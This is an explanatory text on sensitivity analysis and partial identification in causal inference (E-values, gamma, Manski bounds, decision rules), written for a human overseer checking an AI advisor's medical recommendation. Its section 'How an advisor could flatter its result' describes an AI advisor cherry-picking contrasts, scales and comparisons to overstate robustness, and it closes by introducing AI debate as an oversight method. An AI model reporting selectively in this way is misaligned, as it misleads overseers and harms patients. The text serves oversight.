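The classic example dates from 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues defended the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics such as the statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) summarise the reply in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If a hidden trait accounted for the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among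 non-smokers. Nobody had found such a trait, so Cornfield and colleagues argued that confounding alone could not explain the association.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's argument uses only the link between the hidden trait and smoking. A sharper limit also uses the link between the trait and the outcome. Let a be how many times more common the trait is in one treatment group than in the other, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. Suppose that the treatment does nothing and that a share p of the lower-risk group has the trait, so that a share ap of the other group has it. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

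[1 + (b − 1)ap] / [1 + (b − 1)p]

This ratio grows as p grows, but p cannot exceed 1/a, because ap is a share and cannot exceed 1. Setting p = 1/a gives the largest ratio that such a confounder can create out of nothing, known as the bounding factor:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The derivation covers a single yes-or-no trait, but Ding and VanderWeele (2016) proved in the appendix to *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the limit holds for any number of hidden confounders of any kind, if a and b are the largest ratios between any of their levels. B is never larger than a or b, so a confounder can explain a ninefold risk only if both strengths are at least nine.

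VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reducing this to one number, the E-value, by setting the two strengths equal. If a = b = E and the confounder just explains the observed risk ratio RR, then E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For Cornfield's ratio of 9, the E-value is 17.5. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first, so the hospital drug's 0.625 becomes 1.6 and the E-value is 1.6 + √(1.6 × 0.6) = 2.58. A hidden trait that is 2.58 times as common among the untreated and multiplies the risk of death by 2.58 could therefore explain the drug's whole apparent benefit. If both figures were 2 instead, the bounding factor would be 4/3 and the true risk ratio would be at most 0.625 × 4/3 = 0.83, so the trait could explain only part of the benefit.

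Frailty in world B has strengths of 2 and 6, which give a bounding factor of 12/7 = 1.71. This exceeds 1.6, so frailty can remove the effect even though one of its strengths is below the E-value. Many other pairs of strengths would also be enough, such as 2 and 4, or 1.7 and 11. The actual bias in world B is 1.6 rather than 1.71, because reaching 1.71 would require every untreated patient to be frail.

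VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. For the hospital drug, that end is 0.73, which inverts to 1.37 and gives an E-value of 2.08. If the interval already includes 1, this E-value is 1, since no confounding is needed to move the interval to 1.

The same formula gives the confounding needed to move a result to a value other than 1. The overseer's rule for the hospital drug required the whole interval to lie below 0.9. Moving 0.73 up to 0.9 takes a factor of only 0.9 / 0.73 = 1.23, which has an E-value of 1.77. An advisor that reports 2.58 has given a correct number, but the verdict depends on 1.77.

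The E-value depends only on the recorded association, so it is the same in worlds A and B. With a million patients, the E-value for the confidence limit would rise from 2.08 to 2.55, even in the world where the drug is useless.

### What counts as a large E-value

No general E-value threshold separates strong evidence from weak. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur explain in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (2019) that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for death from any cause than for suicide, because several known risk factors for suicide have risk ratios of 5 or 10. The interpretation also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for, because the E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be beyond those variables. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring after adjustment for income, occupation, education and wealth than after adjustment for a college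 degree alone.

VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the range with three studies of breastfeeding:

| Outcome | Observed ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death from respiratory infection, formula only compared with breast milk only | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Ovarian cancer in mothers who breastfed for 6 to 12 months, compared with none | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
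| Childhood leukaemia, breastfed compared with not | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The study of respiratory deaths did not adjust for smoking. If smoking made such a death four times as likely and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, the bounding factor would be 1.6, and the risk ratio would still be at least 2.4 (1.1 to 5.4). The leukaemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result (below 0.001, against 0.006), but a weaker confounder could explain it. Unlike the E-value, the p-value concerns chance, which a bigger study reduces, rather than confounding.

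An effect can be real even when its E-value is low. In *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, Sjölander (2020) reanalysed an early study of smoking in which 12.4% of smokers aged 65 to 69 died within 44 months, compared with 9.8% of those who had never smoked. The ratio of these two risks has an E-value of only about 1.9, even though smoking does cause deaths.

Sjölander also proved that if both strengths reach the E-value, the data are always compatible with no effect, so in a strict logical sense the E-value is never too pessimistic. But most confounders of that strength, especially rare ones, would cause less bias than the maximum possible. Suppose a trait with both strengths equal to 2.58 occurs in 1% of the treated hospital patients and 2.58% of the untreated. It would bias the risk ratio by about 2%, far too little to explain the drug's apparent benefit.

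### Gamma: how differently doctors could treat similar patients

Paul Rosenbaum's gamma, an older measure, describes only the choice of treatment. It is the largest ratio by which two patients with identical records may differ in their odds of getting the drug. In a randomized trial, gamma is 1. In an observational study, the analyst raises gamma until the result could be due to chance and hidden bias together.

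Suppose an analyst pairs each treated hospital patient with an untreated one who looks the same in the records. With the death rates in the example, only the untreated patient would die in about 380 pairs, and only the treated patient in about 230. If the drug did nothing and gamma were 1, either patient would be equally likely to be the one who died in each of these 610 pairs, and 380 would be far more than chance could plausibly explain. With a larger gamma, the probability that it was the untreated patient could be as high as gamma / (1 + gamma). At a gamma of about 1.4, this limit is 58%, and the result is no longer significant. Even with unlimited patients, the gamma at which significance is lost would rise only to 380 / 230 = 1.65.

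The overseer has to judge how strongly something missing from the records could have influenced the doctors. In world B, the odds of getting the drug are 1.75 for robust patients and 0.5 for frail ones, a ratio of 3.5, so frailty's influence is well beyond the tipping point. The calculation assumes the worst about how much the hidden trait affects survival, so the overseer does not have to judge that. It also tests the claim that the drug affects nobody, which is narrower than the claim that its average effect is zero.

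VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people often misread odds ratios as risk ratios. In world B, robust patients have a 64% chance of getting the drug and frail patients a 33% chance, so robust patients are 1.9 times as likely to get it, although their odds are 3.5 times as high. When the treatment is common, a gamma of 3 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

### The robustness value: comparison with recorded variables

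Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced the robustness value in 2020 for analyses that use linear regression. It expresses a confounder's strength as the share it explains of the variation in treatment and in outcome that the recorded variables leave unexplained. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error and d is the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of patients), then with f = |t| / √d,

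robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A regression of death on the hospital drug gives a t-statistic of about −6.1 with 10,000 patients, so f is 0.061 and the robustness value is 5.9%. A hidden trait that explained 5.9% of the variation in both treatment and deaths would reduce the estimate to zero. Frailty in world B explains 9.1% of the variation in treatment, which is above the robustness value, and 3.7% of the variation in deaths, which is below it. Together, these account for exactly the 3-point difference.

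Because few people can say offhand whether 5.9% of the variation is a lot, Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden confounder with a recorded variable. If age explains about 1% of the remaining variation in treatment and in deaths, a hidden confounder would have to be about six times as strong as age to explain away the result. The overseer can ask a specialist whether the records omit anything that important.

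### Limits on departures from parallel trends

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, so its sensitivity analysis examines how departures from that assumption would change the estimated effect. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed in 2023 that the analyst use departures before the policy to bound those after it. The analyst assumes that the later departure was at most M times the largest earlier one, then reports the range of possible effects for several values of M.

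In the example of the two regions, the estimated effect was −2 points, and the adopting region had already been improving faster by 1 point. If M is 1, the true effect lies between −3 and −1 points. If M is 2, the range is −4 to 0, so the conclusion holds only if the trends diverged less than twice as much after the policy as before it. Sampling error widens both ranges. A new intensive care unit that opened in the same month as the policy would be a reason to allow a large M.

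Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the earlier divergence would have continued, within some margin. The estimate then starts at −1 point instead of −2, and a 1-point deviation from the old trend is enough to bring it to zero. The overseer has to decide whether a steady difference in progress or separate shocks of similar size are more plausible for these regions.

### Putting probabilities on the bias

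These tipping points don't include an estimate of how likely a confounder is to reach them. In a Bayesian sensitivity analysis, the analyst states beliefs about the size and direction of the bias as a probability distribution, called a prior, and combines it with the data. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) gives code for doing this in Stan, a free statistical program. It treats the unknown quantities behind an untestable assumption like any other missing data. Its examples include hidden confounders, wrongly recorded treatments and missing outcomes, so the method can handle several biases that an E-value leaves out.

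For the hospital drug, the simplest version needs a prior only for the overall bias factor, the number by which confounding multiplies the apparent benefit. A factor of 1.6 would be enough to explain the entire apparent benefit. Suppose the overseer thinks small biases are more likely than large ones and models the logarithm of the factor with half of a bell curve. The prior chance that the factor reaches 1.6 is then about 8% if the overseer's median guess for it is 1.2, 35% if the guess is 1.4, and 65% if it is 2, and the overseer cannot tell from the records which guess is right.

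Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, uses a prior of this kind but makes an error that an overseer should watch for. He calculates the probability that the overall bias factor exceeds the E-value. The E-value is a threshold for each of the confounder's two strengths, whereas the overall factor only has to reach the risk ratio. For an association between industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, with a risk ratio of 2.41 and an E-value of 4.25, Costa reports a probability of about 0.4% that confounding could explain it. That is the probability, under his prior, of a factor above 4.25. The probability of a factor above 2.41 is about 8%. For the hospital drug, with a median guess of 1.4, the same error lowers the probability from 35% to 6%.

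Statisticians disagree about whether the parameter in a sensitivity analysis needs a concrete meaning. Some, following Rosenbaum, think it is enough to know that the assumption may be false for some reason, according to Jun and Zincenko (2026) in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*. Jun and Zincenko want a parameter that people can interpret, and propose the number of hidden types in the population, such as people with different skill levels. An overseer should side with them, because someone who cannot connect a parameter to patients and doctors has no basis for calling a value plausible.

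### The dispute over E-values

The E-value quickly became popular because it takes seconds to compute, but critics see that ease as a problem. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) feared that automation would give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also objected that the E-value rises almost linearly with the effect estimate and so adds no information.

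*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined the 87 papers that had reported E-values for their own data by the end of 2018. The researchers who reported these 516 E-values considered confounding unlikely to affect the result for 348 and likely for 43, and did not comment on the other 125. The median E-value was 1.82 where they considered it unlikely and 1.88 where they considered it likely, so their judgments seem to have had little to do with the size of the E-value. Only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

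Some researchers have used E-values as a pass-fail test. *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, which links cannabis to birth defects, concludes from its mostly high E-values that hidden confounding "is not a major issue". *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* gives 1.25 as the minimum E-value typically required for an effect to be considered potentially causal. A risk ratio of 1.05 would meet that threshold, because its E-value is about 1.28.

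VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, replied that they had never proposed such cut-offs and that researchers can misuse almost any statistic. They pointed out that the critics' survey included a comparison group of 69 papers without E-values from the same journals, and 52 of these did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They also noted that the median E-value for the confidence limit was higher where researchers were reassured (1.49) than where they were worried (1.28), as expected. However, 33 of the 87 papers reported an E-value only for the estimate.

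VanderWeele went further in 2022, asking in the title of an article whether three of the critics were "opposed to the Cornfield conditions". Like the E-value, Cornfield's ninefold requirement came directly from the observed risk ratio, so rejecting the E-value on that ground would mean rejecting the most famous argument in the field. This is a good answer to the complaint that the E-value adds no information. VanderWeele and colleagues had already acknowledged that it only restates the estimate on a scale that makes confounding easier to judge.

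It is a weaker answer to the complaint about misuse. Cornfield and colleagues could argue that nobody knew of a trait nine times as common among smokers. A typical E-value of 1.8 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.25, and many ordinary traits are strong enough to explain that. The calculation is the same, but with a small ratio most of the work is naming and assessing possible confounders, which most of the 87 papers did not do.

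A deeper problem is that the strengths a and b can be enormous when the bias is small, as Sjölander and Greenland (2022) showed in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study anti-inflammatory painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses, and treated the 14 possible confounders in the records as the full set. The risk ratio was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 after adjusting for all 14, so ignoring every confounder produced a bias of only 7%. Yet the combined strengths of the 14 confounders were 9.93 with the treatment and 261 with the outcome, because a and b compare the most extreme combinations of traits. Someone who knew these strengths and compared them with the unadjusted E-value of 1.79 would have dismissed the result. When the strengths are this large and the bias this small, even a high E-value could make a result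 seem more or less secure than it is.

VanderWeele and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argued that adjusting for a coarse version of a confounder often removes nearly all the bias, and that the coarse version has far smaller strengths. In their example, a confounder has one infinite strength and another of 56. Sorting it into five groups reduces these to 2.2 and 1.6, and adjusting for the groups leaves a bias of less than 1%. They concede that several strong hidden confounders together could easily reach an E-value of 5, and advise researchers to look for better data in that case. So an overseer can use an E-value to think about one missing trait after thorough adjustment, but should not rely on it when the records contain almost nothing about the patients.

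The E-value also accounts for no bias other than confounding. In the earlier example of immortal time bias, a useless drug had a risk ratio of 0.38 because the analyst counted follow-up from the wrong date. That risk ratio has an E-value of 4.7, although the example contains no confounding. Fox, Adrien and colleagues worry in *Invited commentary* that epidemiologists spend so much time on confounding that they neglect problems such as patient selection, measurement error and missing data. Overseers should therefore look for errors in the study design before they interpret an E-value.

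### Language models as sensitivity analysts

An overseer might want an AI system to do both the calculation and the search for possible confounders. In March 2026 Xiang and colleagues tested four models on this (ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They took 11 results from four published studies and gave each model the treatment, outcome, adjusted variables and effect size. The model had to compute the E-value without being given the formula, judge whether hidden confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain the result, and name three possible confounders.

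ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got all 11 E-values right, while DeepSeek's answers were off by up to 0.23. The three accurate models' verdicts on whether confounding could explain each result also roughly followed the E-values. All three called confounding an unlikely explanation for the result on industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, which had the highest E-value (4.25). DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. The accurate models sometimes disagreed where the E-values were lowest. For a result with an E-value of 1.39, Claude and Gemini answered "highly likely" and ChatGPT answered "possibly".

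Xiang and colleagues regard this agreement with the E-values as a success, but a model can achieve it just by converting each E-value into a word such as "robust", which is what the critics object to. A better test would check whether the verdicts reflect what is known about actual confounders. The models tested are also at least a generation old, and newer ones are unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong.

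The suggested confounders are more useful. For smoking and lung scarring, all the models named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to substances such as dust, neither of which the original study had measured. Another of the studies compared five-year survival among Alzheimer's patients on different drug treatments. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini proposed disease severity, an obvious candidate because it influences both what doctors prescribe and how long patients survive. ChatGPT proposed diet, sleep and stress. Xiang and colleagues judged all the suggestions plausible, but nobody estimated how strong the proposed confounders were. To compare a confounder with the E-value, an overseer would need an estimate of its strength from a study that measured it.

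### How an advisor could flatter its result

An advisor can make a result look more robust than it is without stating anything false, whether it is trying to get its recommendation accepted or merely runs several analyses and reports the most convincing one.

The advisor can get a larger E-value by comparing doses that are further apart. Suppose that each additional tablet a day multiplies the risk of death by 0.8. The E-value is 1.8 for one tablet compared with none, but 3.3 for three tablets compared with none, where the risk ratio is 0.51. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that patients whose doses are further apart probably also differ more in other ways, so the larger E-value is not necessarily more reassuring.

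The advisor can also mistakenly put an odds ratio into the E-value formula for risk ratios. The Danish nursing-home study by Bjørk and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.48 for death within a year among residents on antidementia drugs. Putting 0.48 into the formula gives an E-value of 3.6. But death within a year of entering a nursing home is common, so the square root of the odds ratio is a better approximation to the risk ratio. The square root is 0.69, which gives an E-value of 2.2. Either E-value might impress an overseer, but Bjørk and colleagues did not attribute the lower mortality to the drugs.

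Comparisons with recorded variables leave the advisor even more room for choice. Suppose that past hospital stays are 1.8 times as common among the hospital's untreated patients and triple the risk of death, while the corresponding ratios for sex are 1.1 and 1.3. The bounding factor is then 1.42 for past stays and 1.02 for sex, and a hidden confounder would need a bounding factor of 1.6 to explain away the drug's benefit. The advisor could truthfully write that such a confounder would have to be far stronger than sex, or, much less reassuringly, that it would only have to be slightly stronger than past hospital stays.

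The advisor can also omit the sensitivity analysis when the number is low. VanderWeele and Mathur think that researchers already do this, and expect it to continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study. An overseer can likewise require one from the advisor. The overseer should choose the contrast, the scale, the method, any prior and the rule for the verdict before seeing the results. The advisor should list how strongly every recorded variable is related to treatment and to outcome, instead of presenting one chosen comparison.

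The overseer can then turn the result into a question that people who know the patients can answer. For the hospital drug, the overseer can ask a ward doctor, who does not need to know what an E-value is, whether the records leave out anything that is twice as common among patients who did not get the drug and makes death four times as likely.

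## Bounds on the effect and decisions under them

A sensitivity analysis starts from the advisor's assumption and weakens it. The economist Charles Manski instead starts with what the data imply without any assumption about the missing potential outcomes, then adds assumptions one at a time, the most credible first. Each stage usually gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data and the assumptions so far. Economists call an effect partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

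### What the records alone imply

Of the 10,000 patients in the hospital example, 5,000 took the drug and 250 of them died. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,000 would have died if they had taken it, so the number could be anything from none to all of them. If everyone had taken the drug, the death rate would have been between 2.5% and 52.5%. By the same reasoning, with 400 deaths among the untreated, the death rate if nobody had taken it would have been between 4% and 54%. The effect of treating everyone rather than no one therefore lies between

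2.5 − 54 = −51.5 points and 52.5 − 4 = +48.5 points

In general, let p be the share of patients who took the drug, and μ₁ and μ₀ the recorded death rates with and without it. Then

- E[Y(1)] lies between μ₁p and μ₁p + (1 − p)
- E[Y(0)] lies between μ₀(1 − p) and μ₀(1 − p) + p

For a yes-or-no outcome, the first range is 1 − p wide and the second is p wide, so the range for their difference is always 1, or 100 points, wide. Without any data the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the records halve the range. Adding more patients or variables would not narrow it further. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of hospital mortality, gives the bounds for each group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, and these are also 100 points wide.

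The range also always includes zero. At the favourable end, the drug saved all 4,750 treated survivors and would have saved all 400 untreated patients who died. At the other end, it killed the 250 treated patients who died and would have killed all 4,600 untreated survivors. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires an assumption.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Suppose the advisor adds that the drug never harms anyone. Untreated patients who survived would then have survived with the drug too, so the only unknown is how many of the 400 untreated patients who died it would have saved. Treating everyone would therefore give a death rate of at most 6.5%. The 250 treated patients who died would also have died without the drug, so treating no one would give a death rate of at least 6.5%. The effect now lies between −51.5 points and zero.

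This assumption, which economists call monotonicity, rules out harm to any patient, so a drug that saves ten people and kills one violates it. An advisor that uses it cannot cite the resulting range as evidence that the drug is safe, because safety was assumed from the start. The range also doesn't show that the drug works, since it still includes zero.

Other monotonicity assumptions are easier to defend. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of cancer drugs. Trials commonly compare the highest tolerable dose with none. Doctors generally accept that a higher dose controls the disease at least as well and causes at least as many side effects. This assumption bounds the results of an untested middle dose.

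For the hospital drug, a second assumption might be that the untreated patients would have died at least as often as the treated ones if both groups had received the same treatment. Doctors who avoid giving the drug to frail patients would produce this pattern.

| Assumption | Deaths if all take the drug | Deaths if none do | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% to 52.5% | 4% to 54% | −51.5 to +48.5 |
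| The drug never harms | 2.5% to 6.5% | 6.5% to 54% | −51.5 to 0 |
| The untreated were no healthier | 5% to 52.5% | 4% to 8% | −3 to +48.5 |
| Both of these | 5% to 6.5% | 6.5% to 8% | −3 to 0 |
| Unconfoundedness | 5% | 8% | −3 |

With both assumptions, the drug saves between 0 patients in 100 (world B) and 3 in 100 (world A). The advisor's recommendation depends on the step from the fourth row to the last, which is the claim that the two groups were equally healthy. The overseer can now concentrate on that claim.

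They can also ask how wrong the claim could be before the drug's benefit becomes uncertain. Suppose each missing death rate may differ by up to d points from the recorded rate for the same treatment. The effect is then within d points of −3, so the drug certainly helps if d is below 3. Duarte instead proposes relaxing an assumption for a stated share of people and finding the share at which the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. For the hospital drug, that share is 158 patients in 10,000. If 158 of the untreated patients who died were so close to death that doctors withheld a drug that could not have saved them, the death rate among the other untreated patients is 242 / 4,842, or 5%, the same as among the treated. A ward doctor may well find 158 such patients plausible.

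### Incredible certitude

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, criticises analysts who report exact predictions that rest on assumptions they cannot defend. He says they do this because journals reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions.

In the mid-1990s two American research institutes, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), estimated the cost of reducing US cocaine consumption by 1%. RAND's estimate was $34 million by treating users and $783 million by imposing controls in the countries that produce the drug. IDA estimated that operations in those countries would cost only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The director of national drug policy cited RAND's study in Congress to argue for treatment, and a subcommittee chairman used IDA's to argue for interdiction.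 A National Research Council committee, which Manski chaired, concluded that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy. Plausible changes to RAND's assumptions could change its main conclusions as well as its figures.

Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin had shown another way to present such evidence, using records of young male offenders in Utah. Judges had confined 11% of the offenders. Of those confined, 77% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. If the judges had in effect sentenced at random, confinement would raise reoffending by 18 points. With no assumption about the judges, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 55 points to an increase of 45.

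Manski and Nagin then tried two theories of how judges choose. If judges give each offender the sentence that minimises the chance of reoffending, the results suggest that confining everyone would lead to more crime than confining no one. If judges confine the offenders they consider high-risk, the results suggest the opposite. The policy conclusion therefore depended largely on how judges make decisions, which researchers can investigate by talking to them.

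An overseer can require the advisor to present its analysis the same way, and can then look for the assumption at which the recommendation first appears. If the advisor has already built a complete model, it can start from that model and drop the most worrying assumptions first, a suggestion Manski reports from the econometrician Elie Tamer.

### Choosing when the drug might help or harm

The overseer can act without deciding which hypothesis is true, by keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence and applying a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects to the common practice in philosophy and statistics of treating a decision as the acceptance of one hypothesis.

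The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value. The overseer chooses a prior and picks the option with the best average result under that prior. Someone who considers every missing death rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would expect the drug to save 1.5 patients in 100 and would treat everyone, but few people who know the disease would hold that prior.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no probabilities. The death rate could be as high as 52.5% if everyone is treated and 54% if no one is, so the rule is to treat everyone. The rule can be extremely cautious about anything new. Someone following it would never try a new drug that could conceivably be worse than a standard treatment with known results. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that the rule can justify ignoring all the data in a broad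 class of problems.

Manski prefers minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that any available choice would have given. Treating everyone risks a regret of 48.5 points, in case the drug is as harmful as the bounds allow, and treating no one risks 51.5. Now suppose the overseer treats a randomly chosen share δ of patients. The largest regret is 48.5δ if the drug is harmful and 51.5(1 − δ) if it is beneficial. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

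48.5δ = 51.5(1 − δ), so δ = 0.515

Treating 51.5% of patients thus cuts the largest regret to about 25 points.

Minimax regret can favour the option that looks worse in a direct comparison of outcomes. In Utah, offenders who avoided confinement reoffended less often than those who were confined. Yet *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that if judges must confine everyone or no one, minimax regret favours confining everyone, because the largest possible regret is 45 points, compared with 55 for confining no one. The regret from confining no one could be so large because 52.5% of all the offenders had avoided confinement and reoffended, and with no assumptions, confinement might have prevented every one of them from reoffending.

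The hospital result also depends on such extreme possibilities, and the calculation omits the option of letting doctors keep prescribing as they do now. That option gives a death rate of 6.5% if future patients resemble past ones. Treating everyone cannot bring deaths below 2.5%, and treating no one cannot bring them below 4%, so current practice risks a regret of at most 4 percentage points. The random split looks much worse by comparison, because it could raise the death rate to 53% if doctors have been giving the drug to exactly the patients who need it. An overseer who will make no assumptions should therefore leave the decision with the doctors.

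More credible bounds allow a more useful comparison. The table is based on the range from −3 to 0 points and on the assumption that the drug's side effects, if everyone takes it, are as bad as one extra death per 100 patients. The loss is deaths plus side effects per 100 patients, and the expected loss weights worlds A and B equally.

| Choice | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
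| Treat everyone | 6.75 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Treat no one | 7.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Let doctors decide, as now | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Treat a random two thirds | 6.92 | 7.17 | 0.67 |

Maximising expected value leads to treating everyone, the worst-case rule leads to letting doctors decide, and minimax regret leads to the random split. The bounds alone don't determine which rule to use, so an advisor who picks the rule afterwards could defend any of these choices. The overseer should therefore fix the rule beforehand. This may still leave some choice, because Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough ambiguity, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

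Expected value has a practical advantage here. With these side effects, treating everyone has a higher expected value than treating no one if the probability of world A is above one third. The overseer can ask specialists whether it is above one third without asking them for an exact probability.

### Random splits, delay and reversal

A random split between treatments is also an experiment, and Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposes using its results to adjust the split. In his invented example, patients on the standard treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and nothing is known about the new drug. Minimax regret gives the new drug to 30% of the first year's patients, whereas the worst-case rule would never give it to anyone. As each year's deaths narrow the bounds on the drug's effect, the minimax-regret share for new patients changes to 28%, 35%,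 50% and 98% in years two to five. It reaches 100% in the sixth year, when it is clear that patients on the new drug live an average of 4.3 of the five years.

If the overseer can split patients at random, the advisor was wrong to say that no experiment is possible, and the overseer should design the split as a proper trial. But there are often real obstacles to splitting. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for ethical objections, mainly the objection that similar people should receive similar treatment. He replies that a lottery gives everyone the same chance, and that the United States has used lotteries for the Vietnam draft and for immigration visas, but people still end up with different treatments. In his most extreme example, one of two treatments cures a fatal disease, the other does nothing, and nobody knows which is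 which, so splitting the population evenly guarantees that half of it dies.

Some policies, such as a national interest rate, cannot be applied to only some people. Others can, but one person's treatment affects other people. In *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vaccination campaign for people over 60, who may influence their friends' decisions. They derive bounds for cases where the analyst has misjudged how such influence spreads. The bounds for the hospital drug assume that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients.

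An overseer who can't randomize may still be able to wait and collect better data. Suppose 10,000 new patients arrive each year and the overseer gives worlds A and B even odds. Treating all of them prevents 300 deaths a year in world A and none in world B, and the side effects are as bad as 100 deaths a year in either world. Compared with treating no one, the expected gain is 50 deaths a year, or 500 over ten years. Doctors could instead spend one year prescribing as they do now, which means treating half the patients, while recording frailty. The expected gain that year is 25. If the new records show which world is real, the overseer can then treat everyone in world A and no one in world B, for an expected gain of 100 a year over the remaining nine years and 925 over all ten.

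Waiting is expected to cause 25 additional deaths in the first year and prevent 450 over the next nine. In an epidemic that will end within a year, the overseer should treat everyone immediately. Waiting is also a mistake if the new data are unlikely to change the decision, for instance because doctors doubt that frailty is the missing variable.

Reversibility matters because the overseer may choose wrongly. Doctors can stop prescribing a pill but cannot undo an operation, and a policy gets harder to end as people come to depend on it. Refusals can be hard to reverse too. Manski points out that US regulators eventually correct some mistaken drug approvals by monitoring patients, while mistaken refusals are often permanent because nobody uses the drug and so no new data are collected. Treating everyone causes a similar problem, since no untreated patients remain for comparison.

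His compromise for new drugs is a licence to sell a limited quantity for a limited time, with regulators revising the limit as evidence comes in. An overseer could likewise approve the hospital drug for two years, on condition that doctors record frailty and that some patients go without the drug. Because doctors would still choose who gets it, the new data could also be confounded.

### The objection that bounds are useless

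When Manski presented his first bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped develop worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. An overseer who receives a range from −51.5 to +48.5 points may reasonably feel they have learned nothing from the analysis, and put off a decision that patients need now.

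Manski answers that policy makers can cope with ranges. British government departments have to give lower and upper estimates of the costs and benefits of proposed laws, and the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities since 1996. A single figure can also make a prediction look more certain than it is. In 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that the health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, while a former director of the office predicted an increase of $562 billion, and neither gave a range. Manski admits, however, that he cannot refute the claim that some policy makers do better with false certainty, and that better information does not guarantee better decisions in a legislature.

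The objection holds for the range with no assumptions. For a yes-or-no outcome, that range includes zero for every drug, so it can never justify a recommendation. The objection is much weaker against the narrower ranges. When the range is −3 to 0 points, the hospital drug is at best moderately useful and at worst a waste of money with side effects, and every rule in the last table still leads to a decision. Adding assumptions until the range becomes a single number would make the decision easier, but as Manski warns, the benefit is illusory if the assumptions are wrong. The advisor can give the overseer both the range that follows from assumptions the specialists accept and the single estimate with the extra assumption it needs.

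## Having a second AI dispute the claim

Most of the checks so far work only if someone thinks of them. Someone has to suspect frailty before the overseer can ask a ward doctor about it, and someone has to notice that follow-up starts on the wrong date. An overseer who is not a specialist can tell a second AI system to find what is wrong with the advisor's case.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure for debate between two AI systems. Both systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training, hoping that systems rewarded for winning would learn to be honest, but an overseer can also use it to check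 a single recommendation. Both uses depend on their central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

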